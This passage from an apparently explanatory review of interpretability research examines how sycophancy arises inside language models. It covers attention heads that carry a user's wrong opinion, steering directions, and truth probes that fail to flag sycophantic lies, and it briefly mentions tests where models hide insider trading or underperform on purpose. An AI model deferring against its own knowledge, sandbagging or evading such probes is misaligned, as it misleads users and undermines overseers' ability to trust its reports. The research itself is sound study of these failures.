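| Opinion heads, before layer 17 | neither answer strongly | the user's wrong answer strongly, the correct answer only weakly |
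| Answer retrieval heads, from layer 17 | the correct answer | the user's wrong answer |

The answer retrieval heads encode whichever answer the model is about to give. The model answered all of these questions correctly when given plain prompts, so a probe trained on these heads with those prompts could appear to detect truth very accurately. But if the user's stated opinion led the model to a wrong answer, the probe would label that answer as true.

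It is harder to tell what the opinion heads encode. The model adopted the user's answer in every opinion prompt that the researchers analysed, so the probes alone can't show whether these heads encode the user's stance or the model's final answer. The user's stance is more likely, because the heads act before the model has retrieved an answer. A direct test would apply the same probes to questions on which the user is wrong and the model doesn't adopt the user's answer. If the heads encode the user's stance, the probes should still identify the user's answer.

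Ablating the opinion heads, which means setting their output to zero, had the effect we would expect if they carry the opinion. In Llama, ablating a single head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts from zero to as much as 44%, while accuracy on plain prompts fell by at most 6 percentage points. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts.

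The other two models also retrieve the answer late, from layer 18 in Mistral-7B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, but they spread the opinion over more heads. Ablating one head raised accuracy on opinion prompts by at most 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. Patching the ten strongest heads still left 18.6% of Mistral's answers and 23.0% of Gemma's sycophantic.

Most of these heads exist before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Chen and colleagues compared Llama with its base version, which hasn't had that training, and found that the two share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. The late heads have almost identical effects in both models, but the assistant's ten strongest early heads have more than twice the effect they have in the base model.

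For this comparison, the prompt included the assertion "The answer is (B)" without an "I", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to. The early heads still responded, so they may carry any answer asserted in the prompt, not specifically a belief that the model attributes to the user.

### Opinions that share no words with the answer

The researchers started each reply with "I believe the answer is (" and let the model supply the letter. The user's sentence, "I believe the answer is (B)", begins with the same words, so an attention head could complete the reply by finding the earlier copy of these words and repeating what came next. Heads that do this, called induction heads, don't need a representation of anyone's opinion.

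Chen and colleagues checked whether Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were induction heads, and none met both of their criteria. In a further test, the user no longer names hydrogen or its letter, but says that the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". To side with the user, the model has to work out which choice fits the description instead of copying a word. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and a program checked that they shared no content words with the choices they described.

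Mostly the same heads carried the opinion. The table compares the early heads' effects in each new format with their effects in the original one. The last row instead compares their effects for doubt with their effects for a wrong answer proposed in a second turn.

| What the user does | Correlation of head effects | Heads shared among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer to a free-form question | 0.85 | 8 |
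| Proposes a wrong answer in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong answer in other words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Expresses doubt but proposes nothing | 0.27 | 4 |

The new result shows that a model can carry a stated preference from the prompt to the answer even when there is no matching word to copy. The experiments with Alice could not show this, because her word always reappeared in one of the two answers. The new result does not establish what the label-free probes on Chinchilla detected.

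The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one free-form question and patched it into an unrelated question. Patching answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, while patching opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. This makes sense if an opinion head writes something like "the option the user picked", which means little in a prompt where the user picked something else. A probe that read such a pointer would detect which option the user endorsed, but not whether it was true.

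### "Are you sure?"

Users can also express doubt without proposing another answer. In this version, the model first answers correctly, the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model then has to find an alternative by itself. This kind of pushback works largely through different heads than a proposed answer does (last row of the table). Some of the heads that mattered here had the opposite effect when the user proposed an answer.

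Probes on several of these heads could decode the correct answer in the second turn. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress it, which would allow the model to give a different answer. But the correct answer is also the one the model gave in the first turn, and any head can read it from the conversation. The heads may therefore encode the model's first answer, whether or not it was right. To distinguish correctness from repetition, the experiment would need conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong.

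*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives some evidence that these heads respond to the conversation. It compares the 32 heads in Gemma-3 that best predict sycophantic reversals with the 32 that predict them worst. The best predictors attend mainly to the user's disagreement and to the model's apologetic phrases, such as "You are absolutely right", while the worst attend more evenly to the whole dialogue.

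How often models give in to this kind of doubt depends heavily on the set-up. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on only 0.8% of the questions it reliably knew. That left 12 examples, too few to analyse the model's heads. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same words on MMLU questions and report that the same model reversed itself 75% of the time. Chen's team kept only questions that the model still answered correctly after every swap of letters or texts between the choices, and read the answer from a single token. This may explain part of the gap.

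### Overridden, erased or never retrieved

Earlier work had placed the effect of a user's opinion in the later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion before MMLU questions and tested seven models, which agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed runs with and without the opinion diverging at around layers 16 to 19. They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but by their own measure, the model never strongly favors the correct answer when the prompt contains an opinion. This fits the later finding that the model retrieves the user's answer in place of the correct one, without retrieving the correct answer first.

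Wang and colleagues also patched activations from Llama's plain runs into its opinion runs, which cut sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47% on plain prompts. They patched at layer 32, where they judged the runs to differ most, although elsewhere they put the largest difference at about layer 23. Layer 32 is the last layer and its activation directly determines the output, so swapping it changes the answer almost by definition and gives little evidence of where the opinion entered.

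Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the stronger claim that a wrong hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes to identify the correct letter on medical questions without hints, then applied them without retraining to the same questions with a hint from a "Board-Certified Physician". In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint changed the model's answer, probe accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues explain that the activations now encode the hinted answer where the probe learned to find the correct one.

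The probes may have learned to read the letter the model is about to give, which is also the correct letter when the model answers correctly. That would explain the result without erasure. The hint also came after the question and the choices, so it couldn't have changed the activations at those tokens, which don't depend on later text. At most, the correct answer disappeared from the activations at the tokens after the hint.

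The fall from above 90% suggests that the correct answer was present at first and then displaced, but the logit lens showed no early preference for it. The two results may be compatible, because a trained probe can detect information that isn't yet in the form of a prediction.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found that persuasion can also work through the tokens of the answer choices. They gave models from four families factual questions with a passage arguing for a wrong answer placed before the choices. A few attention heads in the middle layers largely determined the answer by copying whichever option they attended to. In the Llama-3 model, the strongest of these heads was in layer 17, where Chen's team later found that retrieval begins. Restoring only that head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average,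 while restoring its whole output raised it by 47.

The head's attention depends mostly on a single number computed from each option's activation, and the option with the highest number gets the most attention. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the passage and change these numbers so that the wrong option has the highest one. In this account, the persuasive text changes the activations at the options, while Chen's team found the opinion at the last token of the prompt.

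Both accounts can be right. A passage can change the options' activations only if it comes before them, as it did in this experiment. When the user objects in a second turn, the options come before the objection, so the opinion can reach the answer only through later tokens. The opinion heads at the last token provide such a route. When the opinion comes first, both routes are available, and no one has measured how much each contributes.

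Sun, Kong and colleagues also trained probes that separate the correct option from the one the passage promotes. The training data left out the other wrong options, so the probes could have learned to detect which option the passage promotes. Their success therefore doesn't establish that the model still marks the correct option as true. A correction that adjusts the copying heads' attention gives better evidence that the model keeps the relevant knowledge. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and preserved about 95% of decisions on ordinary prompts.

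### Who holds the opinion

Wang and colleagues found that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority barely affected how often a model agreed, changing the rate by at most 4.4%. If a model represented the user as a person with beliefs, we might expect it to give more weight to an expert. In a plot of Llama's activations along their main directions, the different levels of expertise overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the model doesn't encode expertise. That conclusion is stronger than the plot supports, because the plot shows only the largest differences between activations. As the film reviews showed, a model can represent something clearly along a less prominent direction.

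Joswin and colleagues found the opposite on medical questions. With a wrong hint from a physician, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 15% of the time. The same hint reduced accuracy less as the speaker's rank fell, and it had almost no effect when it came from a first-year student. Both teams tested this Llama model, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. Wang's users spoke in the first person before the question, while Joswin's experts appeared in a hint after it. According to *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end made five models more sycophantic, by up to 9.9 points. Order therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that it determines whether a model responds to rank.

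It also matters whether the opinion belongs to the person the model is talking to. Wang and colleagues found 13.6% more sycophancy on average when the speaker said "I believe" than when the prompt reported that "they believe". The user's identity may matter less. Sun, Jun and colleagues trained a base model on conversations in which the other party was always called "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic towards people whose names weren't in the training data as towards John. They conclude that having someone to address triggers sycophancy, regardless of who it is.

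Researchers have separately tested whether models represent what other people believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, where she still believes the jug contains oat milk. For each attention head, they trained one probe to predict what was true and another to predict what Noor believed. Probes on many heads could predict what was really in the jug. Most heads gave no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

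These representations affect the model's answers. Mistral answered 33% of questions about a character's false belief correctly. When Zhu and colleagues added a direction for statements that the character believes but that are false, accuracy rose to 66%. On stories where the character's belief was true, the same change lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%.

The researchers treat the story's reality as the model's own belief, but the model got it from the same text that describes Noor. The experiment separates two points of view within a story. It doesn't compare a speaker's claim with something the model learned in training, and no one in the story tells the model what to think.

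Later studies suggest that this separation exists but is fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted models' representations of other people's beliefs but left their representations of reality fairly stable. Representations of belief also became more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports attention heads that encode a character's point of view in a model that takes video as input. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies heads in two families of small models that help separate general knowledge from a named person's beliefs. Without this separation, a model told that James expects the World Cup final to be in Los Angeles may give Los Angeles as the real venue. This error resembles sycophancy, except that no one has asked the model to agree.

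Zhu's team and Chen's team both studied versions of Mistral-7B, so someone could compare their two groups of heads to see whether the heads that track Noor's belief also carry a user's opinion. If they do, sycophancy would draw on the model's representation of other minds. If not, an opinion may reach the answer simply as a suggested option.

### Layer and token position

These results mean that a probe's location matters as much as its training. Suppose a user states a wrong opinion after a question and its choices, and the model adopts it. A probe on the choice tokens can't detect the opinion, because the model processed those tokens before the opinion appeared. At the last token, a probe on the opinion heads would detect the user's answer, and a probe on the answer retrieval heads would detect the answer the model is about to give. If the user states the opinion first, the choice tokens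 may also carry traces of it.

Most truth probes read the whole residual stream, not single heads. By the late layers, the stream at the last token may contain both the user's opinion and the model's answer, and which one a probe follows then depends on its training data. Reading the stream before the user gives an opinion avoids this problem and might recover the model's original judgment, but it cannot show whether the user changed that judgment.

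The layer numbers apply only to the models in which researchers measured them, and small models from 2024 may not be a good guide to much larger ones. Chen and colleagues also left out the questions on which none of the wrong opinions changed Llama's answer, which made up 67% of those it reliably knew. The opinion heads may carry the user's answer on those questions too, but with stronger evidence outweighing it, or they may respond only when the model is about to agree with the user. In the first case, a probe on these heads would read what the user asserts, and in the second, it would read whether the model is about to agree.

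## Does agreeing with a mistaken user look different inside from agreeing with a correct one?

The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found bring the user's answer to the end of the prompt before the model retrieves an answer. The user was wrong in every exchange in that analysis. But users are often right, and a model agrees with them in much the same words. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations behind both kinds of agreement. They look alike in early layers but differ sharply in middle ones, and the researchers conclude that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. However, the two also differ in whether the user's claim is true, so a model that represented only truth and agreement might produce the same result.

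### How the study labels agreement and praise

The simplest dataset consists of arithmetic problems. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5 or 6, and the replies fall into the same four cases as in the Canberra example: genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement, correction and mistaken disagreement. Eight other datasets adapt Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts, including negated versions.

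Vennemeyer and colleagues label praise separately from agreement. In the praise examples, the reply opens with a compliment such as "You are brilliant". The researchers introduce the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so a compliment for simple subtraction can't be sincere. Some replies without praise contain faint compliments such as "a passable question", so a classifier can't identify praise just by detecting a remark before the answer.

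The study included only questions the model could answer when the prompt contained no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies. This filter prevents ignorance from being mistaken for sycophancy, but it also means the study can't separate truth from the model's baseline answer.

The sycophantic replies come from templates. When the model wrote its own replies to the filtered questions, it almost never agreed with a false claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues took the activation at the end of each reply, so it reflects a finished exchange rather than a decision about whether to defer.

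For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means direction. The sycophantic direction contrasts sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, corrections and mistaken disagreements. The direction for genuine agreement likewise contrasts it with everything else, including sycophantic agreement.

### One agreement signal becomes two directions

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the two agreement directions have a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It falls to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rises moderately from layer 35. The praise direction stays nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and when they analysed each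 dataset separately.

In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier recognised 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements but could barely distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one. It labelled 53% of agreements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. In the late layers, it labelled 93% of them correctly. The early layers seem to carry a generic agreement signal that reflects whether the reply matches the user's claim, but not whether the claim is true.

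That signal may reflect only matching words, because a reply that agrees in these templates repeats the user's answer. The label-free probes may also have picked up only matching words in the case of Alice's opinion.

A probe that detects only agreement can still have a fairly high AUROC for sycophantic agreement. It ranks every sycophantic example above every disagreement and level with every genuine agreement. If the four kinds of exchange are equally common, its AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, even though it can't distinguish a mistaken user from a correct one. The directions in Qwen's early layers scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with more than 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

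### Truth and agreement could explain the split

To see whether the split requires a representation of sycophancy, suppose the model has none. Let the activation at the end of a reply be a constant vector *m* plus two others. The model adds *g* if the reply agrees with the user and subtracts it if not, and adds *t* if the reply is true and subtracts it if not. The four averages are then:

genuine agreement = m + g + t

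sycophantic agreement = m + g − t

correction = m − g + t

mistaken disagreement = m − g − t

If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

genuine direction = (4/3)(g + t)

sycophantic direction = (4/3)(g − t)

If *g* and *t* are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is

cosine = (|g|² − |t|²) / (|g|² + |t|²)

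where the bars denote length. A cosine of 0.99 means that *t* is about 7% as long as *g*. At 0.6 it is half as long, and at 0.07 it is 93% as long. A truth signal that starts out weak and grows until it nearly equals the agreement signal would therefore produce the layer profile that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. The exact lengths are only illustrative, because the cosines for Qwen compare the main directions across nine datasets, not a single pair of averages.

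Agreeing with a mistaken user should look somewhat different inside the model from agreeing with a correct one, unless the model stops representing truth when its reply echoes the user. "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is false whether or not a user said it first, and Marks and Tegmark used the same averaging method to find truth directions at the end of similar statements.

The study's contrasts don't distinguish this explanation from a dedicated representation of sycophancy, but further analysis of its data could help. Agreement is equally common among true and false replies, so subtracting the average of all false replies from the average of all true ones leaves only the truth signal. If this direction separated genuine from sycophantic agreement as well as the published ones do, there would be little need to assume a dedicated representation. If the published directions separated them better, the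 result would still be ambiguous, because the difference could reflect whether the user's claim was true rather than whether the model had deferred. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and they describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* makes a more direct comparison in a different setting. It trains probes on Gemma-3's attention heads to detect when the model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it, and compares them with probes that detect true answers to single questions. The average cosine between the two sets of probe weights was −0.22. It should be near −1 if sycophancy were only falsehood, because the weights would then point in opposite directions. About a third of the 32 strongest heads were the same for both kinds of probe.

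Even directions for a single behaviour don't align perfectly across datasets. For Llama-3.3-70B, the directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues derived from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine of at most 0.68. But −0.22 is a much weaker relation, which suggests that a probe for giving in to doubt picks up more than falsehood, perhaps including the user's disagreement or the model's apology.

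### How selective is the steering?

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour, by adding them to the activations while the model answered. Half the users' claims were true. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement made up about 50% of replies and sycophantic agreement about 0%. They therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down.

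The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The last column is the share of layers where the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour, counting changes below 1 point in the others as 1 point.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change | Share of selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
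| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

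Adding or subtracting each direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. This is good evidence that praise has a separate mechanism. But a model with only a truth signal and an agreement signal could produce the same results for the two kinds of agreement. Adding the sycophantic direction, *g* − *t*, would push such a model towards agreement and falsehood, and subtracting the genuine direction would push it towards disagreement and falsehood.

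| Steering | When the user is wrong | When the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add *g* − *t* | Both pushes favour the user's answer, so sycophantic agreement rises | The pushes oppose each other, so little changes |
| Subtract *g* + *t* | The pushes oppose each other, so little changes | Both pushes work against the user's answer, so genuine agreement falls |

The pushes cancel best when *g* and *t* have similar strength. In Qwen3-30B, the steering effects first appear at around layer 20, where the two agreement directions are diverging. Removing directions doesn't settle the question either. Vennemeyer and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that carried one behaviour and could still detect the others in later layers. But *g* + *t* and *g* − *t* are at right angles when *g* and *t* are equally long, so deleting one would leave the other intact.

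The baselines would also hide some side effects of steering, because genuine agreement can't rise above 50% in this test and sycophantic agreement can't fall below zero. Buchan (2026) warns in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that such limits can make an intervention look more precise than it is. He built a direction in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, then asked the model about both sides of each topic. Agreement with false factual claims was already close to zero and stayed there, but agreement with the corresponding true claims, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%.

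Steering with Buchan's direction, however, cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed whichever side the user took, but by only 14% on correct statements that the model had accepted about as often before steering. He also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement vary along largely different directions, although the steering direction overlaps equally with both. Most of the topics where the model endorsed both sides were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, while the correct statements were settled facts. The activations may therefore differ because of the subject matter as much as the kind of agreement.

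Vennemeyer and colleagues also used questions about common misconceptions, which partly avoided the problem of agreement rates too close to 0% or 100% to move much. Qwen3-30B agreed with false suggestions in 49.8% of replies and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering against the sycophantic direction lowered agreement with false suggestions by 4.5 points and with true ones by 0.2. Adding the genuine agreement direction raised agreement with true suggestions by 2.9 points and with false ones by 0.9. These effects are fairly selective but small, even at eight times the steering strength used on the simpler questions. The researchers didn't filter for what the model knew, so some of the "sycophantic" replies may have been errors it would have made anyway.

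In longer conversations, where users built on a false assumption or kept pressing it, the evidence was mixed. The sycophantic direction made the model first give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. It also increased reversals per conversation by 0.14, but the genuine direction increased them by 0.10.

### Agreement on matters of opinion

Factual questions make it hard to separate deference from falsehood, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user says something false. Questions of opinion avoid this problem. If a user says that modern art is the greatest form of art, and the model objects but later agrees, no fact makes its first position true and its second one false. A probe that detects the change must be responding to something other than truth, such as the model's new stance or the wording of its reply.

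*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual and opinion conversations. In the factual ones, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion ones, the user states a strong view and the assistant takes a more neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten phrases, such as "That's not correct", and the model under study writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the reply sycophantic if it accepted the claim or adopted the opinion, and a human agreed with 88% of a sample of these labels.

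Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations, with equal average length. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream at the end of the final reply, then tested each probe on both kinds of conversation. The table shows the AUROC.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
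| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on facts worked almost as well on opinions as a probe trained on opinions did. It couldn't have done this by detecting falsehood, so much of what it learned must be common to giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Llama, the factual probe did only a little better than chance on opinions, so it must have relied largely on features that the opinion conversations lack or that work differently there. Falsehood may be one of them, but the two datasets differ in other ways too, and separate probes distinguished factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models.

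Baez and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means direction for each type of sycophancy and used each direction to steer both types. In Gemma, the two directions had a cosine of 0.84. Steering could change the rate of factual sycophancy by 68 points with the factual direction and 64 with the opinion direction, and the rate of opinion sycophancy by 82 points with the factual direction and 80 with the opinion direction. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. The rate of factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual direction and 11 with the opinion direction, and the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 points with the factual direction and 59 with the opinion direction. Like the probe results, these results indicate that the two types have closely related representations in Gemma and more distinct ones in Llama.

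The shared component in Gemma may reflect the wording of its replies rather than a representation of deference. A classifier that saw only the words of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual conversations, against 0.98 for the probe on activations. On opinions, it reached 0.91 against 0.93. When Gemma gives in on either facts or opinions, it tends to use phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies". The probe reads the activation after the reply, so it may be responding to this wording, as Baez and colleagues acknowledge. In Llama, the word classifier reached 0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions, so the activations carried somewhat more information than it could use.

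The factual labels are also less informative about truth than they seem. One reply that counts as non-sycophantic acknowledges the disagreement and praises questioning beliefs but doesn't repeat the correct fact. GPT-5-mini wrote the first correction in each conversation, so when the model under study reverses that correction, it doesn't show that the model abandoned its own baseline answer.

Some opinion questions also have an answer the model prefers. In Buchan's experiment, Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the opposite view, which suggests a stable preference. If a model treats its preferences somewhat like facts, a probe could register the preference instead of the user's stance. Asking about both sides, as Buchan did, identifies topics on which the model agrees with the user whichever side they take. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and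 Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a direction for agreement with opinions that is almost at right angles to one for factual correctness, which is some evidence that the two signals can be separate.

### What a probe confuses at each depth

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on exchanges in which the user is always right. Every true reply agrees with the user and every false one disagrees, so the difference of means is 2(*g* + *t*). In an early layer, where *t* is tiny, this difference is almost purely an agreement direction. The probe would score sycophantic agreement as true, just like genuine agreement, and corrections of the user as false.

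In a middle layer, where *g* and *t* are about equally strong, the same training data would produce a probe that responds to both. A sycophantic reply would score high on agreement and low on truth, and a correction would do the opposite, so their overall scores would both be near the middle. The probe would no longer confidently label sycophantic replies as true, but it still couldn't rank corrections above them.

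If a probe is instead trained on genuine and sycophantic agreement together, agreement is constant and the difference of means is 2*t*. In a middle layer, such a probe could tell a true reply from a false one even when both repeat the user's answer. It would be much less able to do so in an early layer, because the activations there barely distinguish the two.

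## Do probes trained on factual truth notice when a model defers to a user?

Ying and colleagues found that truth probes barely distinguished honest replies from sycophantic ones, in which a model drops its correct baseline answer and repeats a user's wrong one. A probe that reads truth should give the sycophantic replies low scores because they are false. Most truth probes might seem well suited to detecting them, since they learn from plain statements that no user has endorsed or denied and so have little opportunity to mistake agreement for truth.

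### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues trained their probes on five kinds of claim. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true claims for the first four kinds and then turned them into false ones, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand.

| Kind of truth | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
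| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on an action | The opposite verdict |

Each of the first four sets has about 600 true and 600 false claims. In these sets, the user says "Please tell me a fact" and the assistant replies with the claim. The ethical set has 4,000 examples adapted from an existing dataset. In each example, the user describes an action and the assistant says it is wrong or not wrong. The user never gives an opinion about the answer in any of the five sets.

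### Matched pairs with an expert user

Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic replies by looking for MMLU questions, mainly in science and mathematics, on which an expert user's opinion changed the model's baseline answer. The users had strong credentials, such as a physics professorship at Stanford, and claimed to be confident. If the model answered A at baseline but switched to D after the user named D, the researchers labelled the reply a sycophantic lie.

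They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question from the same user. In their example, the user now names A and the model answers A. The model wrote both replies itself, whereas the sycophantic replies in Vennemeyer's study came from templates. The two replies share the same topic, difficulty and biography, and the model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't use any of these to tell them apart.

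The researchers filtered the pairs in two ways, keeping either examples in which the model gave its answer a probability above 0.5 or examples in which its baseline answer was correct. With the first filter, some "lies" could be true, because an expert might persuade the model to correct a mistake. With the second, every switch is to a wrong answer. The probes performed much the same on both sets, so their failure doesn't come from treating the model's mistakes as its beliefs.

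However, a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model deferred. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) initially labelled replies as sycophantic if the answer moved towards the user's opinion. They concluded that many of these changes were probably random, since adding an opinion also moved some answers away from it. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for every kind of lie in the study, it changed about a quarter of them, and the original and revised labels differed most for sycophancy. Ying's confidence filter should remove some random changes, but probably not all. But even a random switch from a correct answer produces a false reply, so a truth probe should still give it a low score.

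### A set in which true statements count as lies

A second test checks whether a probe responds to literal truth or to what the user expects. Ying and colleagues took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and placed them after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They labelled the false statements honest because they do what the user asked, and the true statements lies because they go against the request.

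These labels reverse the usual relation between truth and honesty. A probe that responded only to literal truth would rank the lies above the honest statements and have an AUROC of 0, while one that responded only to the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1.

### Good transfer between facts, near chance on deference

The main experiments used the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on the residual stream at layer 33, averaging the activations over all the tokens of the assistant's reply. They chose this layer and method because this combination transferred best between the five kinds of truth. They did not select a layer for sycophancy, so another layer might have worked better for it.

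Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one kind of truth transferred to the other four and to some existing tests of deception, in which models hide insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie in a role. The probes' AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Earlier probes, including Marks and Tegmark's and a CCS probe, failed on sycophantic lying too.

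One account of agreement is that a model combines an agreement signal *g* with a truth signal *t*. If *t* took the same form in every context, a probe trained on facts would also detect it in the sycophantic replies. Both replies in a pair agree with the user, so *g* would be the same in each, and *t* alone would separate them almost perfectly. The probe's AUROC of 0.55 suggests that *t* is much weaker in these replies or lies along a different direction.

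The probes may fail partly because of the answer format. "Peter Pan cannot fly" is a complete claim, but "I believe the best answer is (D)" is true or false only in relation to a question and its choices. A useful control would test the factual probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions, without any user opinion. If the probes failed there too, the problem would be the multiple-choice format rather than deference. Without this control, the experiment shows that the probes miss sycophantic lies, but it doesn't show that deference is the reason.

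A probe trained on the sycophancy pairs did separate lies from honest replies, so the activations reliably differ between the two. But the probe could be detecting a conflict between the user's answer and the model's baseline answer, rather than whether the final reply is true, because those answers conflict in every lie and match in every honest reply. This would explain why the probe also transferred poorly to the factual sets, which contain no user answers. Its AUROC on definitional claims, for example, was 0.60.

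The researchers would need to test the probe on corrections, where the user is wrong and the model keeps the right answer, to tell whether it detects conflict or falsehood. The probe would score corrections like sycophantic lies if it detects conflict, and like honest replies if it detects falsehood.

### Blindness and reversal

A probe can fail in two ways. It can score both groups alike, which gives an AUROC near 0.5, or consistently rank the wrong group higher, which gives an AUROC well below 0.5. We might expect a probe that tracks what the user asserts to reverse the ranking on sycophantic lies, so an AUROC near 0.5 might seem to rule out a stance confound.

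In Ying's pairs, the user endorses the model's answer in both the lie and the honest reply, so a probe that read only the user's stance would give both replies the same score. The table shows the AUROC we would expect from several idealised probes on these pairs, and on another test in which the user is always wrong and the model either corrects the user or gives in.

| What the probe responds to | Honest agreement vs sycophantic lies | Corrections vs sycophantic lies |
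|---|---|---|
| Truth of the reply | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truth and agreement, equally | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conflict between the user and the baseline answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| None of these | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ying's result rules out a strong, consistent reading of truth, but the agreement probe and the blind probe look the same in the first column, and only the second test distinguishes them. Corrections would be harder to collect in matched pairs, because a model usually either gives in to a given user on a given question or doesn't. The researchers could sample repeatedly, or compare groups of different questions with similar baseline confidence.

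By contrast, a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on the five kinds of truth. The probe had learned to give true statements low scores because they were the lies in its training data. It tended to do the same on ordinary facts, ranking false statements above true ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, so the probe still carries information, unlike one with an AUROC of 0.5, which would stay at 0.5 when reversed.

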